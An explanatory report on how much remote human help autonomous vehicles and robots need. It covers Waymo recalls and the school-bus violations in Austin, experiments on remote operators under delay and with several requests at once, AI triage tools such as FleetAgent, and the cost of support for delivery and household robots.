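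The freeway incidents followed a similar course, except that the first countermeasures failed within weeks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may either have failed to recognise the construction zone or have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

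Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo near San Mateo that month, told The New York Times what such an event was like from inside. The car swerved through the cones, sped up to highway speed in the closed lane and passed a truck and workers while police officers shouted at it to stop. He pressed the button for support, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway. (Waymo's passenger support team is separate from the assistants who advise its cars.)

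Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. When the first car of the day drives into a closed lane, a person watching the whole fleet could divert the rest. Clusters like these are an argument for some standing oversight, whereas isolated mistakes would mainly have shown a need for better software. The oversight would take only a few people for a very large fleet.

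Waymo pulled its cars off freeways again, updated the software between 16 and 29 June, and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car enters a zone anyway, so its fix for a software fault gives people a larger role, at least as a backup.

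The June update doesn't seem to have fully solved the problem. Hogan reported that Waymo recalled its software again in November 2026, partly over closed freeway lanes. Koopman had already said of Waymo's trouble with floods and construction zones that "they haven't been able to fix them", in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

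American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars usually do, but in the autumn of 2025 a software update made some of them start moving again too early.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company programs its cars not to get in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were holding it up, and drove past to clear the way. Waymo traced 12 traffic citations to this fault. It sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November.

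School buses stop every weekday morning, so this was hardly a rare event. The update had made the cars worse at something they had handled better before. Models don't account for failures like this if they assume that a fleet learns each kind of situation once and never forgets it.

The Austin school district released footage of 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo traced only 12 citations to the update, so some of the violations probably had other causes.

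An incident on 12 January 2026 involved a different failure, this time by a person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it from video. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that met an oncoming school bus on a five-lane street in Austin. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

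Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent its remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. The assistant, who worked at Waymo's centre in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hit. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined why the assistant answered incorrectly.

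All seven companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argued that this case casts doubt on that claim, and asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence or had seen outdated video. The assistant was in Michigan, so the longer delays to Waymo's overseas centres can't have caused the incident.

A car's ability to reject advice probably protects less here than it does against a badly drawn path. If an assistant proposes a path that would hit a cyclist, the car can compare it with what its sensors detect. But this car requested help because it could not confidently determine whether the signals were active, so it had no firm conclusion to compare with the assistant's answer. Companies might do better to have two people answer such questions, or to keep the car stopped whenever its own estimate and the assistant's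 answer disagree.

The car had stopped correctly and would have obeyed the law if it had waited until the bus moved off, but the assistant's advice led it to commit a violation. The case shows that having a person on call is not enough to prevent mistakes. It doesn't show how often assistants make them or whether they do better than the software on average, which researchers have to test by experiment.

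### The school district's attempt to help

Waymo and the district had disagreed for months by then. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Waymo had refused. In early December, Hafezizadeh, a district official, offered buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they ran tests for four hours, according to School Transportation News. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said.

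Pickford, a district police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". His comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because a ticket teaches only one human driver and thousands of others go on to make the same mistake. Waymo's cars all use the same software, so any fault will keep causing violations until engineers correct it, but a correction that works can reach every car within days.

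The parking-lot session's result is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Four hours with parked buses may not have reproduced the traffic in which the cars made mistakes. Waymo also needed time to turn the recordings into new software, and the later violations may have happened before it finished. One violation that winter happened because a human gave the car a wrong answer. More recordings of buses would have prevented it only if they had raised the car's confidence enough that it did not request help.

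But the violations continued long enough to show that neither the November update nor the tests had solved the problem. Waymo had committed at least four violations after the update by the time the NTSB opened its investigation, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

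In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the school bus violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but that can mislead because the period after the fix was much longer. The school year began about three months before the update reached every car, and NHTSA opened its query nearly a year after the update. If violations had happened at a constant rate whenever schools were open, roughly three quarters would have come after the fix. A majority is therefore compatible with a falling rate, especially as the fleet was growing. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the rate fell. Waymo says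 it has received no citations since March, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) could not verify this.

Software may have fixed the specific fault that Waymo described in its recall, but the wider problem of its vehicles passing school buses continued for at least four months afterward.

### When stopping is itself the hazard

Waymo's car in Austin would have been fine if it had stayed where it was, but in other incidents stopping caused the trouble. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 11 public accounts of automated vehicles that got into difficulty around people and emergency services. They argue that the minimal risk condition protects against collisions but doesn't account for how a stopped vehicle affects everyone else.

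In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and blocked the traffic lanes. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In March 2026, a Waymo stalled in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. Emergency workers had to move the car by hand.

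In 2025, a delivery robot hesitated while crossing a street in Hollywood and held up a fire engine. Even small robots have to cross roads, where a stop of a few seconds can matter.

Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that organisations report incidents inconsistently. Only seven of the 11 accounts describe a robot that stopped or hesitated in someone's way. Others describe nearly the opposite, such as cars that drove through emergency scenes or away from a police officer. The accounts show that safe stops can cause harm, but not how often they do.

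Even so, they weaken the argument that a stopped robot can wait in a queue and so a small remote staff is enough. A car in front of an ambulance can't wait, so such requests need the larger reserve calculated earlier for merging cars. The operator also has to recognise urgent requests and answer them first.

Software could also reduce this need. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' hand signals almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, though only in controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. A car that understood a police officer's wave could get out of the way before a remote assistant opened the video. They also recommend better remote guidance and teleoperation, so they don't expect software to manage alone yet. NHTSA's administrator has since told companies that emergency scenes are not edge cases.

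### Setting the incidents against the miles

Each recall covers every car that carried the faulty software, including cars that never encountered the situation that exposed the fault, so the number of cars recalled can be much larger than the number that failed.

| Recall | Cars covered | Events Waymo listed | First countermeasure | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 | More violations, at least until March 2026 |
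| Floods, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 car | Limits on where and when cars drive, 20 April 2026 | Permanent remedy still unfinished at the time of the filing |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | Limits on freeway driving after the April events | Seven of the 13 entries, then a software update in June and another recall in November |

Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At that pace, they would have driven more than 20 million miles in the 38 days that included all 13 construction-zone entries, or about 1.7 million miles per entry. Most of those miles were nowhere near a closed freeway lane, so the low rate doesn't show that the cars handle closures well. The share of closures they handled correctly would be a better measure, but Waymo hasn't published it.

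Fleet growth also increases the number of incidents. Waymo issued three recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, compared with three in the previous 22 months, so recalls became nearly three times as frequent. Over roughly the same period, its fleet grew more than fivefold, from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000. Recalls per car therefore fell, but that isn't a reliable sign of progress, because one recall can cover a single event or dozens.

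Publicity affects which incidents become known. The bus in the January case had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and Austin's school district released its videos to the press. Similar violations would mostly go unseen in places without such cameras. The cameras also catch human drivers, who, according to Waymo, committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin before the district reduced the number. Waymo says its cars do better than people around school buses, but comparing them would require knowing how many buses each group encountered.

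Successful help gets even less attention. One exception came in January 2026, after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Public incidents can show how remote help fails, but not how often it fails or how often it prevents something worse.

Waymo's crash record is better than these incidents might suggest. In its own comparison, the company reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But crash rates don't measure how often the cars need help. A car that waits at a dark junction for twenty minutes adds nothing to the crash figures, and neither does one that passes a school bus without hitting anybody. A company could even lower its crash rate by making its cars stop more readily, which would make them get stuck more often.

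The cars in the crash record also had remote assistants on call for every mile, so the record can't show how safe the cars would be without that help. To find out, Waymo would have to estimate what would have happened if the car had carried on alone each time an assistant changed a car's plan.

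## Whether a remote person does better than a machine in rare situations

Even if robots keep needing help in rare situations, a fleet needs human assistants only as long as they answer its requests better than any software the company could use instead. Researchers have tested remote operators under delay, in fog and with several vehicles at once, but these experiments mostly compare people with other people, or one screen with another. A direct test would give people and software the same requests and score their answers.

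The usual argument for people is that they can make sense of things they have never seen. Royal Holloway's *New research outlines the role of the remote operator* (2021) gives the example of a novelty trailer in the shape of a dog. Software may classify the trailer as an animal and then be unable to predict sensibly how an animal moving at motorway speed will behave, while a person would recognise it as a trailer. The same article reports 110 disengagements by Waymo's test cars in 2019 and attributes 61 of them to perception problems. But those figures describe the software of 2019, and the people who took over were sitting in the cars, not operating them remotely.

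Many requests also call for more than recognising an object. Koopman writes that remote assistants may have to judge, for example, whether it is the car's turn at a one-lane bridge, whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, whether to enter the opposing lane to get around an obstruction, and whether it is safe to move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. Drivers make such decisions every day, but a remote assistant has to make them through a screen, perhaps after seeing the street for only a few seconds.

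### What a person can take in from a distance

Visually distracted drivers who take over from automation at the wheel need about seven seconds to regain awareness of the traffic around them, according to research cited by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020). A remote assistant may have been looking at a different city a moment earlier, and Royal Holloway expects remote operators to need longer.

A typical Waymo session lasts a few seconds. That may be enough for a remote assistant to answer a narrow question, such as whether the left lane is closed, because the assistant doesn't need to know what every cyclist is doing. It is less likely to be enough if the right answer depends on something outside the question.

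Giving people more to look at doesn't always help. Mutzenich (2022) found in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* that people understood a remote driving scene less well when they also had a rear-view video. In another of her experiments, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video through a headset instead of on a screen.

In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 drivers to remotely assist a simulated vehicle at a busy city junction, with and without fog, and compared the view from the driver's seat with views from above and from behind the vehicle. The view affected how long people took to decide, but the best view depended on the scene. Boxes drawn around other road users helped make up for the fog. Such boxes also reduced collisions in an earlier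 experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people decided when a vehicle could make a difficult left turn.

In a real vehicle, the boxes would come from the vehicle's own sensors, including ones that can detect objects a camera misses. A remote person helping a vehicle in fog would then rely on software to find the other cars, and without it might judge the scene less accurately than the vehicle's own system. If the person has an advantage, it is in knowing what to do about the objects once they are visible.

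People also make mistakes in clear weather. Koopman describes a January 2024 case in which a Waymo car ran a red light because a remote operator gave it the wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, though nobody reported an injury. This case and the later school-bus error show that remote operators can get even ordinary traffic signals wrong, but not how often they do.

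### Errors under delay

Delay does the most harm in remote driving, where a person steers by a picture that is out of date. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which 28 licensed drivers used a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors to drive a simulated car. They drove around cones, along a winding road and into a parking space, each time with a total delay of 0, 0.3 or 0.6 seconds added to the equipment's own 0.07 seconds.

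On the cone course, the median speed fell from about 12 mph without added delay to 11 mph with 0.3 seconds of delay and 9 mph with 0.6 seconds. At the longest delay, the drivers also left their lane significantly more often and held a less steady line. On the winding road, a delay of 0.3 seconds made little difference to their steering, but 0.6 seconds made it less steady. The drivers' median rating of their workload rose from 4.5 to 7.5 and then 13 as the delay increased.

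Delay had no significant effect on parking, which people did at about 3 mph. This fits Tesla's decision to limit remote driving to low speeds, but it is weak evidence that delay is harmless at those speeds. The researchers didn't use their lane-keeping measures for parking, and most drivers turned the wheel as far as it would go whatever the delay, so only speed and acceleration could show a difference. Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 0.3 seconds is acceptable for skilled and trained remote drivers, but called the results first tendencies.

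These results probably don't apply to most advice. A delay of 0.6 seconds matters a great deal to someone steering a car at 30 mph, because the car travels about 26 feet in that time, but it makes no difference to someone telling a stopped car which lane the cones have closed. Waymo's overseas assistants, whose delay is within the range the experiment tested, can therefore give that advice as well as anyone nearby.

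Delay could still matter when a remote person's answer goes out of date quickly. If a car requests help judging whether a gap in traffic is big enough, the gap may have closed by the time the answer arrives. The car then has to check the gap itself, and if it can do that reliably, it may not have needed help.

### Several requests at once

The earlier staffing calculations assumed that each assistant handles one request at a time. If assistants could handle two at once equally well, a large fleet might need only about half as many.

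Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested this with 23 people who had no experience of remote operation. In a simulation, the participants guided automated cars through motorway road works. One to four cars needed help at the same time, and the participants had two minutes to get them all through. They drew a path with the mouse, clicked a series of points, or picked one of up to three paths suggested by the software. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, so the researchers classed all three methods as remote assistance.

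People missed more requests and left cars waiting longer as the number of simultaneous requests rose. Their average workload score, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three requests at once may be appropriate. They also report that people were most satisfied with two. But they describe lower satisfaction scores as better, and they give averages of −0.86 for one request and 0.47 for two, which would mean that people preferred one.

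This limit applies to the number of requests an assistant has open at once, not the number of robots per assistant, because most of a fleet needs no help at any given moment. Handling several requests at once would save time mainly when an assistant has to watch a car follow a path, because the assistant could start on another request in the meantime, whereas a yes-or-no question involves no such wait.

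The way people gave their guidance mattered almost as much as the number of cars. The workload score was 9.7 for drawing paths and 6.1 for picking a suggested one. Picking also led to fewer missed requests, especially when four cars needed help. So people did best when software had already worked out the possible paths. However, the suggestions in the simulation always included at least one suitable path. In a situation the car can't handle, all of its suggestions may be wrong, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice.

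People who watch a fleet can also interfere too much. Bogg and Birrell tested a display that gave remote operators a timer for stationary vehicles and an alert ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions, so without it some operators evidently stepped in when the vehicle would have managed by itself.

### Less practice and harder cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with leaving people to handle whatever a machine can't. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the cases its designers couldn't solve. As the automation improves, operators get less practice and face harder cases.

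If this applies to remote assistance, people could become worse helpers as requests become rare. A fleet operator might then keep its assistants for the hardest situations and find that they handle those badly.

The two parts of her argument can look the same in a company's records. Suppose assistants answer 900 easy requests and 100 hard ones, and get 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones wrong. They make 19 mistakes, an error rate of about 2%. If software then takes over all the easy requests, the assistants make 10 mistakes in 100 requests, and their error rate rises to 10%, though nobody has lost any skill. To detect a loss of skill, a company would have to compare answers to equally hard requests over time.

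A proper test would follow working assistants for months, reduce the number of requests that half of them receive, and then give everyone the same hard cases. The experiments described above don't do this. Colley and colleagues kept each person for about 80 minutes and noted that the participants were alert and fresh.

The best reply to Bainbridge is that a large fleet can pool its requests. In the earlier example, 100,000 robots each ask for help once in 1,000 hours, so seven assistants on duty would each handle about 14 requests an hour, or more than 100 in an eight-hour shift. Someone assigned to watch ten of those robots would get one request every 100 hours, or about one every two and a half working weeks. Bainbridge's worry about lack of practice is therefore serious for continuous monitoring and small fleets, but much less serious for a busy pool of assistants.

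Pooling doesn't ensure that anyone has practised a particular kind of situation. If there were 10,000 equally common kinds, an assistant with 100 requests a shift would see each of them two or three times a year. If a few kinds were much more common than the rest, most would come up far less often. General practice at reading traffic probably helps with all of them. But an assistant who answers and moves on to the next car may never learn that the last answer was wrong, and people don't improve much without that feedback.

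Companies can make up for some of this by training assistants on recordings of rare cases, including ones that colleagues got wrong. They could also slip old cases with known answers into the queue, which would help keep assistants alert and measure their error rate.

### Software in the assistant's role

Software can sort requests so that people see the urgent ones first, prepare an answer for a person to approve, or answer without a person. Only the last would end the need for human assistants.

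Motional plans to train a model on the solutions its remote assistants provide. When an assistant draws a path and the car follows it out of trouble, the company has both the path and a record of everything the car had detected. It can use these as training examples without paying anyone to label them. In a similar situation, the model can then propose a path for the assistant to approve. Motional also plans to use other software to rank requests for help by whether there had been a crash, whether emergency vehicles were involved, whether the car had a passenger and how long it had been stuck.

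Motional would also use its assistants to test new driving software. They would judge an updated model's proposed solutions in the control room before the model went into the cars.

The plan speeds up answers at first, and later it could remove the need to ask. Once a model proposes good paths for a certain kind of obstacle nearly every time, Motional can put what the model has learned into the car instead of keeping it in the control room. The company expects assistants to intervene less as this happens. But the model learns from paths that people drew, so people must first solve each new kind of problem. A path that worked once may also have worked partly by luck.

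*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts vehicles by urgency and explains each one's situation to a human operator, who provides the guidance. Each vehicle sends a short message with the nearby lanes, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and its own planned path. A language model in a data centre then describes the scene, assesses the plan and scores how urgently the vehicle needs attention. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger.

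The researchers tested it on 1,982 examples based on recorded drives. To create bad plans, they replaced the human driver's path with one from a different type of manoeuvre, such as accelerating instead of holding a steady speed. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the descriptions and scores, and people then checked and corrected them.

FleetAgent misjudged the urgency in 12.1% of the examples, compared with 13.6% to 16.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, depending on the input format, and 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Any score below the human one counts as an error, but a score up to two points above it doesn't. With this error rate, an operator couldn't yet safely ignore every vehicle with a low score, though it doesn't mean that FleetAgent missed 12% of dangerous plans.

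The general-purpose models in this comparison are now old, and newer ones may do better. The test is also weak evidence about rare situations, because it combined ordinary street scenes with unsuitable plans. No operators took part, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the explanations saved time or led to better decisions. FleetAgent took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, which is fast enough to rank stopped cars but too slow to prevent most crashes.

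A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, could in principle use the video to answer the car's request for help without a remote person. But a model that correctly describes a burst water main may still give the wrong advice about whether to reverse away from it. A convincing test would use real requests from situations the car couldn't handle, including some where it should have stayed put.

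Koopman thinks cost will inevitably push companies to use language models for remote assistance, whether or not the models are good enough. If he is right, the disappearance of human assistants wouldn't prove that software had become better than they were. He also imagines an underpaid assistant with a timer running down, who sees the software's message that all is well and presses "proceed". A company that times its assistants this way would still pay for a person but would get little more than the software's judgement.

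### Whether the helper fails in the same cases

An important objection to replacing remote helpers with a second model is that it may have the same weaknesses as the first. Driving models learn from similar recordings, so a scene missing from one model's training data is probably missing from the other's.

A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a helper to another model. Two models might each misread 1,000 of 100,000 scenes, making both 99% accurate. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model misreads only about ten of the 1,000 scenes that the first misreads. If half of their mistakes coincide, it misreads 500 of them, so it is wrong half the time when the first model needs help.

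FleetAgent has this problem because it receives only the vehicle's own list of lanes and objects. If the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, the list omits them too, and the plan to drive on looks safe. FleetAgent can catch a bad plan when the list is accurate, but it can't correct errors in the list. It might also have missed the mistake when the Waymo car drove into a flood. The car had detected the water, but FleetAgent's messages describe lanes and moving objects and would need some way to include a flood.

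A remote human assistant also relies on the vehicle's cameras, so fog or a dirty lens can keep both the person and the software from seeing well. But the person didn't learn to see from the company's driving data. Someone who has never seen a dog-shaped trailer can still work out what it is from what they know about dogs, trailers and people's sense of humour.

A larger model outside the car has some of the same advantages as a remote person. It can learn from a huge range of pictures and text unrelated to driving, so it may well recognise the trailer. It can spend several seconds on a question, while the software in a moving car has to decide almost at once. It can also use views the car doesn't have, such as video from roadside cameras or from another car that passed a minute earlier.

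Giving a remote model this extra time is already practical. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a full set of camera images took 0.8 to 1 second to send over a public 5G network, and GPT-4o took about 6 seconds to respond. That is roughly as long as a distracted driver needs to regain awareness. Sending images constantly from every car would be expensive, which is why FleetAgent uses short messages, but a helper that only answers requests would need images occasionally.

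It is less clear how much the extra time would improve the answer. Waymo's cars solve most of their own problems while they wait for an assistant, but many of those problems may disappear because the scene changes, for example when a delivery van drives off, rather than because the car has had longer to work things out.

The large model's wider knowledge is the strongest part of the reply, but this advantage may not last. If a company uses the large model to train the smaller one in the car, the car will need help less often, but both models will be more likely to make the same mistakes when the car does need help. Different views of the scene should stay useful for longer, because training can't enable a car to see what is behind a lorry.

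Software helping from a data centre depends on its connection to the car, just as a remote human assistant does. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that gets remote help through a construction zone it wasn't designed to handle alone. If the link fails halfway, the car may have no reliable way to stop safely. Replacing the person with software would solve this only if the software ran in the car.

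Operators could use the requests they have already logged to measure the overlap in mistakes. They would take the cases where an assistant rightly changed the car's plan, give a large model the same video, and count how often it reached the same answer as the assistant. They would also need to include cases the assistant got wrong, since a model that merely matched people would repeat their errors.

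A company could greatly reduce its number of remote assistants by letting software answer a car's request whenever the software's answer matches the car's own best guess, and sending only the disagreements to people. But if both models make the same error about a scene, their answers match, and the request never reaches a person who might have noticed the mistake.

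## Delivery robots, household robots and older automated machines

Most of the evidence so far comes from cars on public roads. Whether it applies to another machine depends on how varied the machine's surroundings are, how safe it is for it to stop, and how much is lost while it waits for help. Varied surroundings lead to more requests for help. The other two factors determine how quickly someone must respond, and so how many spare staff an operator has to keep on duty.

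| Machine | Surroundings | If it simply stops | Cost of waiting for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Public roads in many cities | Usually safe, but dangerous on a fast road | A late passenger, perhaps a blocked street |
| Pavement delivery robot | Pavements and road crossings | Seldom dangerous, but often in someone's way | A cold meal, perhaps a blocked pavement |
| Household robot | Homes, no two alike | Usually harmless, unless it is carrying something or balancing | A chore done later |
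| Delivery drone | Mostly open air, on planned routes | Impossible in the air, so it must hover, return or land | A draining battery |
| Driverless metro train | Closed track | Safe, but trains behind it stop too | Thousands of late passengers |
| Lift | Closed shaft | Safe | Serious only with someone inside |

Household robots probably have the most varied surroundings of these machines, but they can wait longest for help. Metro trains have the least varied surroundings but can wait the least time for help.

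### Pavement robots

Starship Technologies, an Estonian company whose six-wheeled robots deliver groceries and hot food, says it cut human interventions per kilometre by seven eighths between 2018 and 2025. Robotaxi companies do not disclose how much their need for help has fallen. Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza* reports that Starship's fleet grew from 127 robots to 2,414 over the same period, and the distance they drove each year rose from 116,000 kilometres to 5.2 million.

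If that reduction covers the same years, total interventions still rose more than fivefold, because the fleet drove 45 times as far. But each robot needed about 70% fewer interventions a year, even though it drove more than twice as far. The theory of rare events predicts this pattern for a growing fleet.

In the power-law model, a rate that falls by seven eighths while mileage grows 45-fold implies that *a* is a little above 2, which matches one of the more hopeful rows in the earlier table. This estimate is rough at best, because it rests on two data points from Starship alone, the company doesn't define "intervention", and its hardware also improved over the same period.

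The starting point also matters, and Starship's was poor. MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers* (January 2018) reported that sidewalk delivery robots needed a helping hand "a lot of the time". Each Starship robot then cost $5,500, and the company was aiming for $2,250. Starship engineer Kristjan Korjus said this meant that "every sensor is quite crappy".

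Cheap deliveries also leave little money for remote help. Suppose Starship's robots needed help once a kilometre in 2018 and now need it once every eight kilometres, and that each intervention takes two minutes. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier, an intervention costs $1, so the cost of help for a four-kilometre round trip would have fallen from $4 to 50 cents. But Starship wants the whole delivery to cost less than £1, or about $1.34, so remote help would still take more than a third of the budget. Waymo's remote help costs more, at an estimated 88 cents a trip, but that is a much smaller share of a taxi fare. A delivery company may therefore have to reduce requests for help further than a robotaxi company to make remote staff a negligible part of its costs.

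These robots weigh about 35 kg and travel at walking pace, so stopping is easier for them, except when they are crossing a road. Starship Technologies says its robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision". If one crossing in 100,000 went wrong, a robot would get stuck in a road more than once a day. Starship has added a simple back-up computer that does nothing except get a failed robot to the other side. This automates the most urgent kind of rescue, which is far easier with a slow, light robot than with a car in traffic.

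A robot that stops on the pavement can still block someone in a wheelchair. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* describes two robots in Miami that stood face to face, blocking each other, until one backed out. Robots have also got stuck in snow and smashed into glass bus shelters. Yet Trevor Thomas, who manages the delivery robot programme in Santa Monica, says complaints are infrequent in his city, where Coco Robotics runs 50 to 100 robots. This is only moderately reassuring, because people who can't get past a robot don't always complain to the city.

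Serve Robotics is an American company with about 2,000 pavement robots. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, remote supervisors monitor the fleet by video and help when necessary, for example at road crossings or when a robot can't find a way forward. One supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. If a supervisor's command would cause a collision, the robot should override it and stop.

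Serve doesn't expect to do without people soon. It argues that a machine that never needs human help takes much more time and money to build than one that can rely on occasional support. Motional takes a similar view of the rarest situations.

Serve's best-known figure is its delivery completion rate. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said in November 2026 that Serve completes 99.9% of the deliveries it picks up and that better autonomy is reducing the cost of support staff, according to NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. But a delivery counts as complete no matter how many times a supervisor helped, so the rate doesn't measure how much support the robots get. BTW Media makes the same point and finds that Serve discloses neither its rate of remote assistance nor its number of robots per supervisor.

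Serve's staffing gives a rough idea of the total human effort. At the end of 2025 it had 380 employees, 49% of them in operations, or about 186 people. BTW Media reports that on an average day in the last quarter of that year, 547 robots were in service for a combined 6,676 hours. If the 186 people each worked 40 hours a week, each hour of their work supported about six hours of robot service. These people may include depot and repair staff as well as supervisors, and the figure leaves out any contractors, so it doesn't measure how often the robots need remote help.

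Coco Robotics (2026) says that every ten robots it deploys create about one full-time operations job. Those jobs include maintenance, charging and field support as well as remote assistance, so Coco could have far more than ten robots per remote assistant.

Remote work is also easier to share across cities than work on the street. Serve operates in 40 cities, so it has about 50 robots in each on average. One control room can cover every city, but a crew in Miami can't fetch a damaged robot in Chicago. As remote requests become rarer, local crews could become the larger expense.

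*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), which draws on fieldwork, describes field operators quietly following supposedly autonomous delivery robots along their whole routes, a practice it calls "staged autonomy". A company that did this could truthfully report that it had no remote assistants. The robots also made extra work for shop staff, who had to fit awkward orders into a fixed compartment, whereas a human rider could hang a drink on the handlebar.

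### Household robots

Household robots are at a much earlier stage. The best-documented example is NEO, a humanoid robot that 1X sells for $20,000. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tested it in October 2025, every task required a remote operator who watched the home through the robot's cameras (DroneXL, 2025). Merritt (2026) reported in February that NEO still needed help, in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. According to OODA Loop, 1X planned to deliver the first robots by December 2026 but had not said which functions would work without a person at launch.

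If NEO hasn't learned a chore, its owner can book a session with one of 1X's "Experts". According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot directly. This teleoperation occupies a person for the whole chore, whereas a robotaxi's remote assistant can tell the car which lane is closed and then move on.

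The cost depends on how many hours people book. At $30 an hour, one hour a week costs about $130 a month, roughly a quarter of NEO's $499 monthly rent as reported by AI News. An hour a day would cost over $900, more than the rent itself. So 1X can afford to use human operators to teach robots unusual chores, but not to do the daily housework for long.

Booking lets 1X schedule its operators in advance instead of keeping spare staff for busy periods. If each home booked one hour a week, an operator working 40 hours could serve 40 homes. 1X would then have 40 robots per operator, almost the same ratio as Waymo's, even if the robots couldn't do any chores alone.

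1X says this won't be necessary for long. In a press release, the company claims that NEO can now attempt tasks and handle objects that were absent from its training data. NEO uses a world model to predict what a successful action would look like, then carries out that action. A demonstration video shows it ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and operating a toilet seat. The video is evidence that some learning transfers to new tasks, as with the imitation-learning robots discussed earlier, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

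A success rate measured in unfamiliar homes would be far more useful. A fair trial would test the robot in homes where it had never trained, set the list of chores beforehand, and count every attempt, including those in which a person stepped in. It would also need many homes because, by the rule of three used earlier for crashes, a robot that did one chore perfectly in 30 homes could still fail in up to 10% of others.

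To finish a long chore without mistakes, a robot has to do each step very reliably. If it loads 30 items into a dishwasher and handles each one correctly 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 74% of the time. Whether it then needs a person depends on the mistake. It can leave a fork on the counter, but broken glass has to be cleaned up.

#### Why homes may have a longer tail

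Engineers design roads to resemble one another. Lane markings, signs and right-of-way rules are similar across a country, and drivers who break the rules risk a fine. Kitchen cupboards, by contrast, have no standard layout or contents. A robotaxi also has essentially one job, carrying people from one place to another, while a household robot's owner can request anything from ironing to finding a lost earring. Cloth, bags and cables change shape as the robot handles them, so even a familiar object can present a new problem.

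Each household robot sold is like a robotaxi company's move into a new city, because lessons from one home may not help in the next. Suppose each home contains 1,000 awkward objects and arrangements, of which 950 also turn up in other homes and 50 are unique to that home. The manufacturer needs to solve the shared ones only once, but 100,000 homes would still contain five million unique ones.

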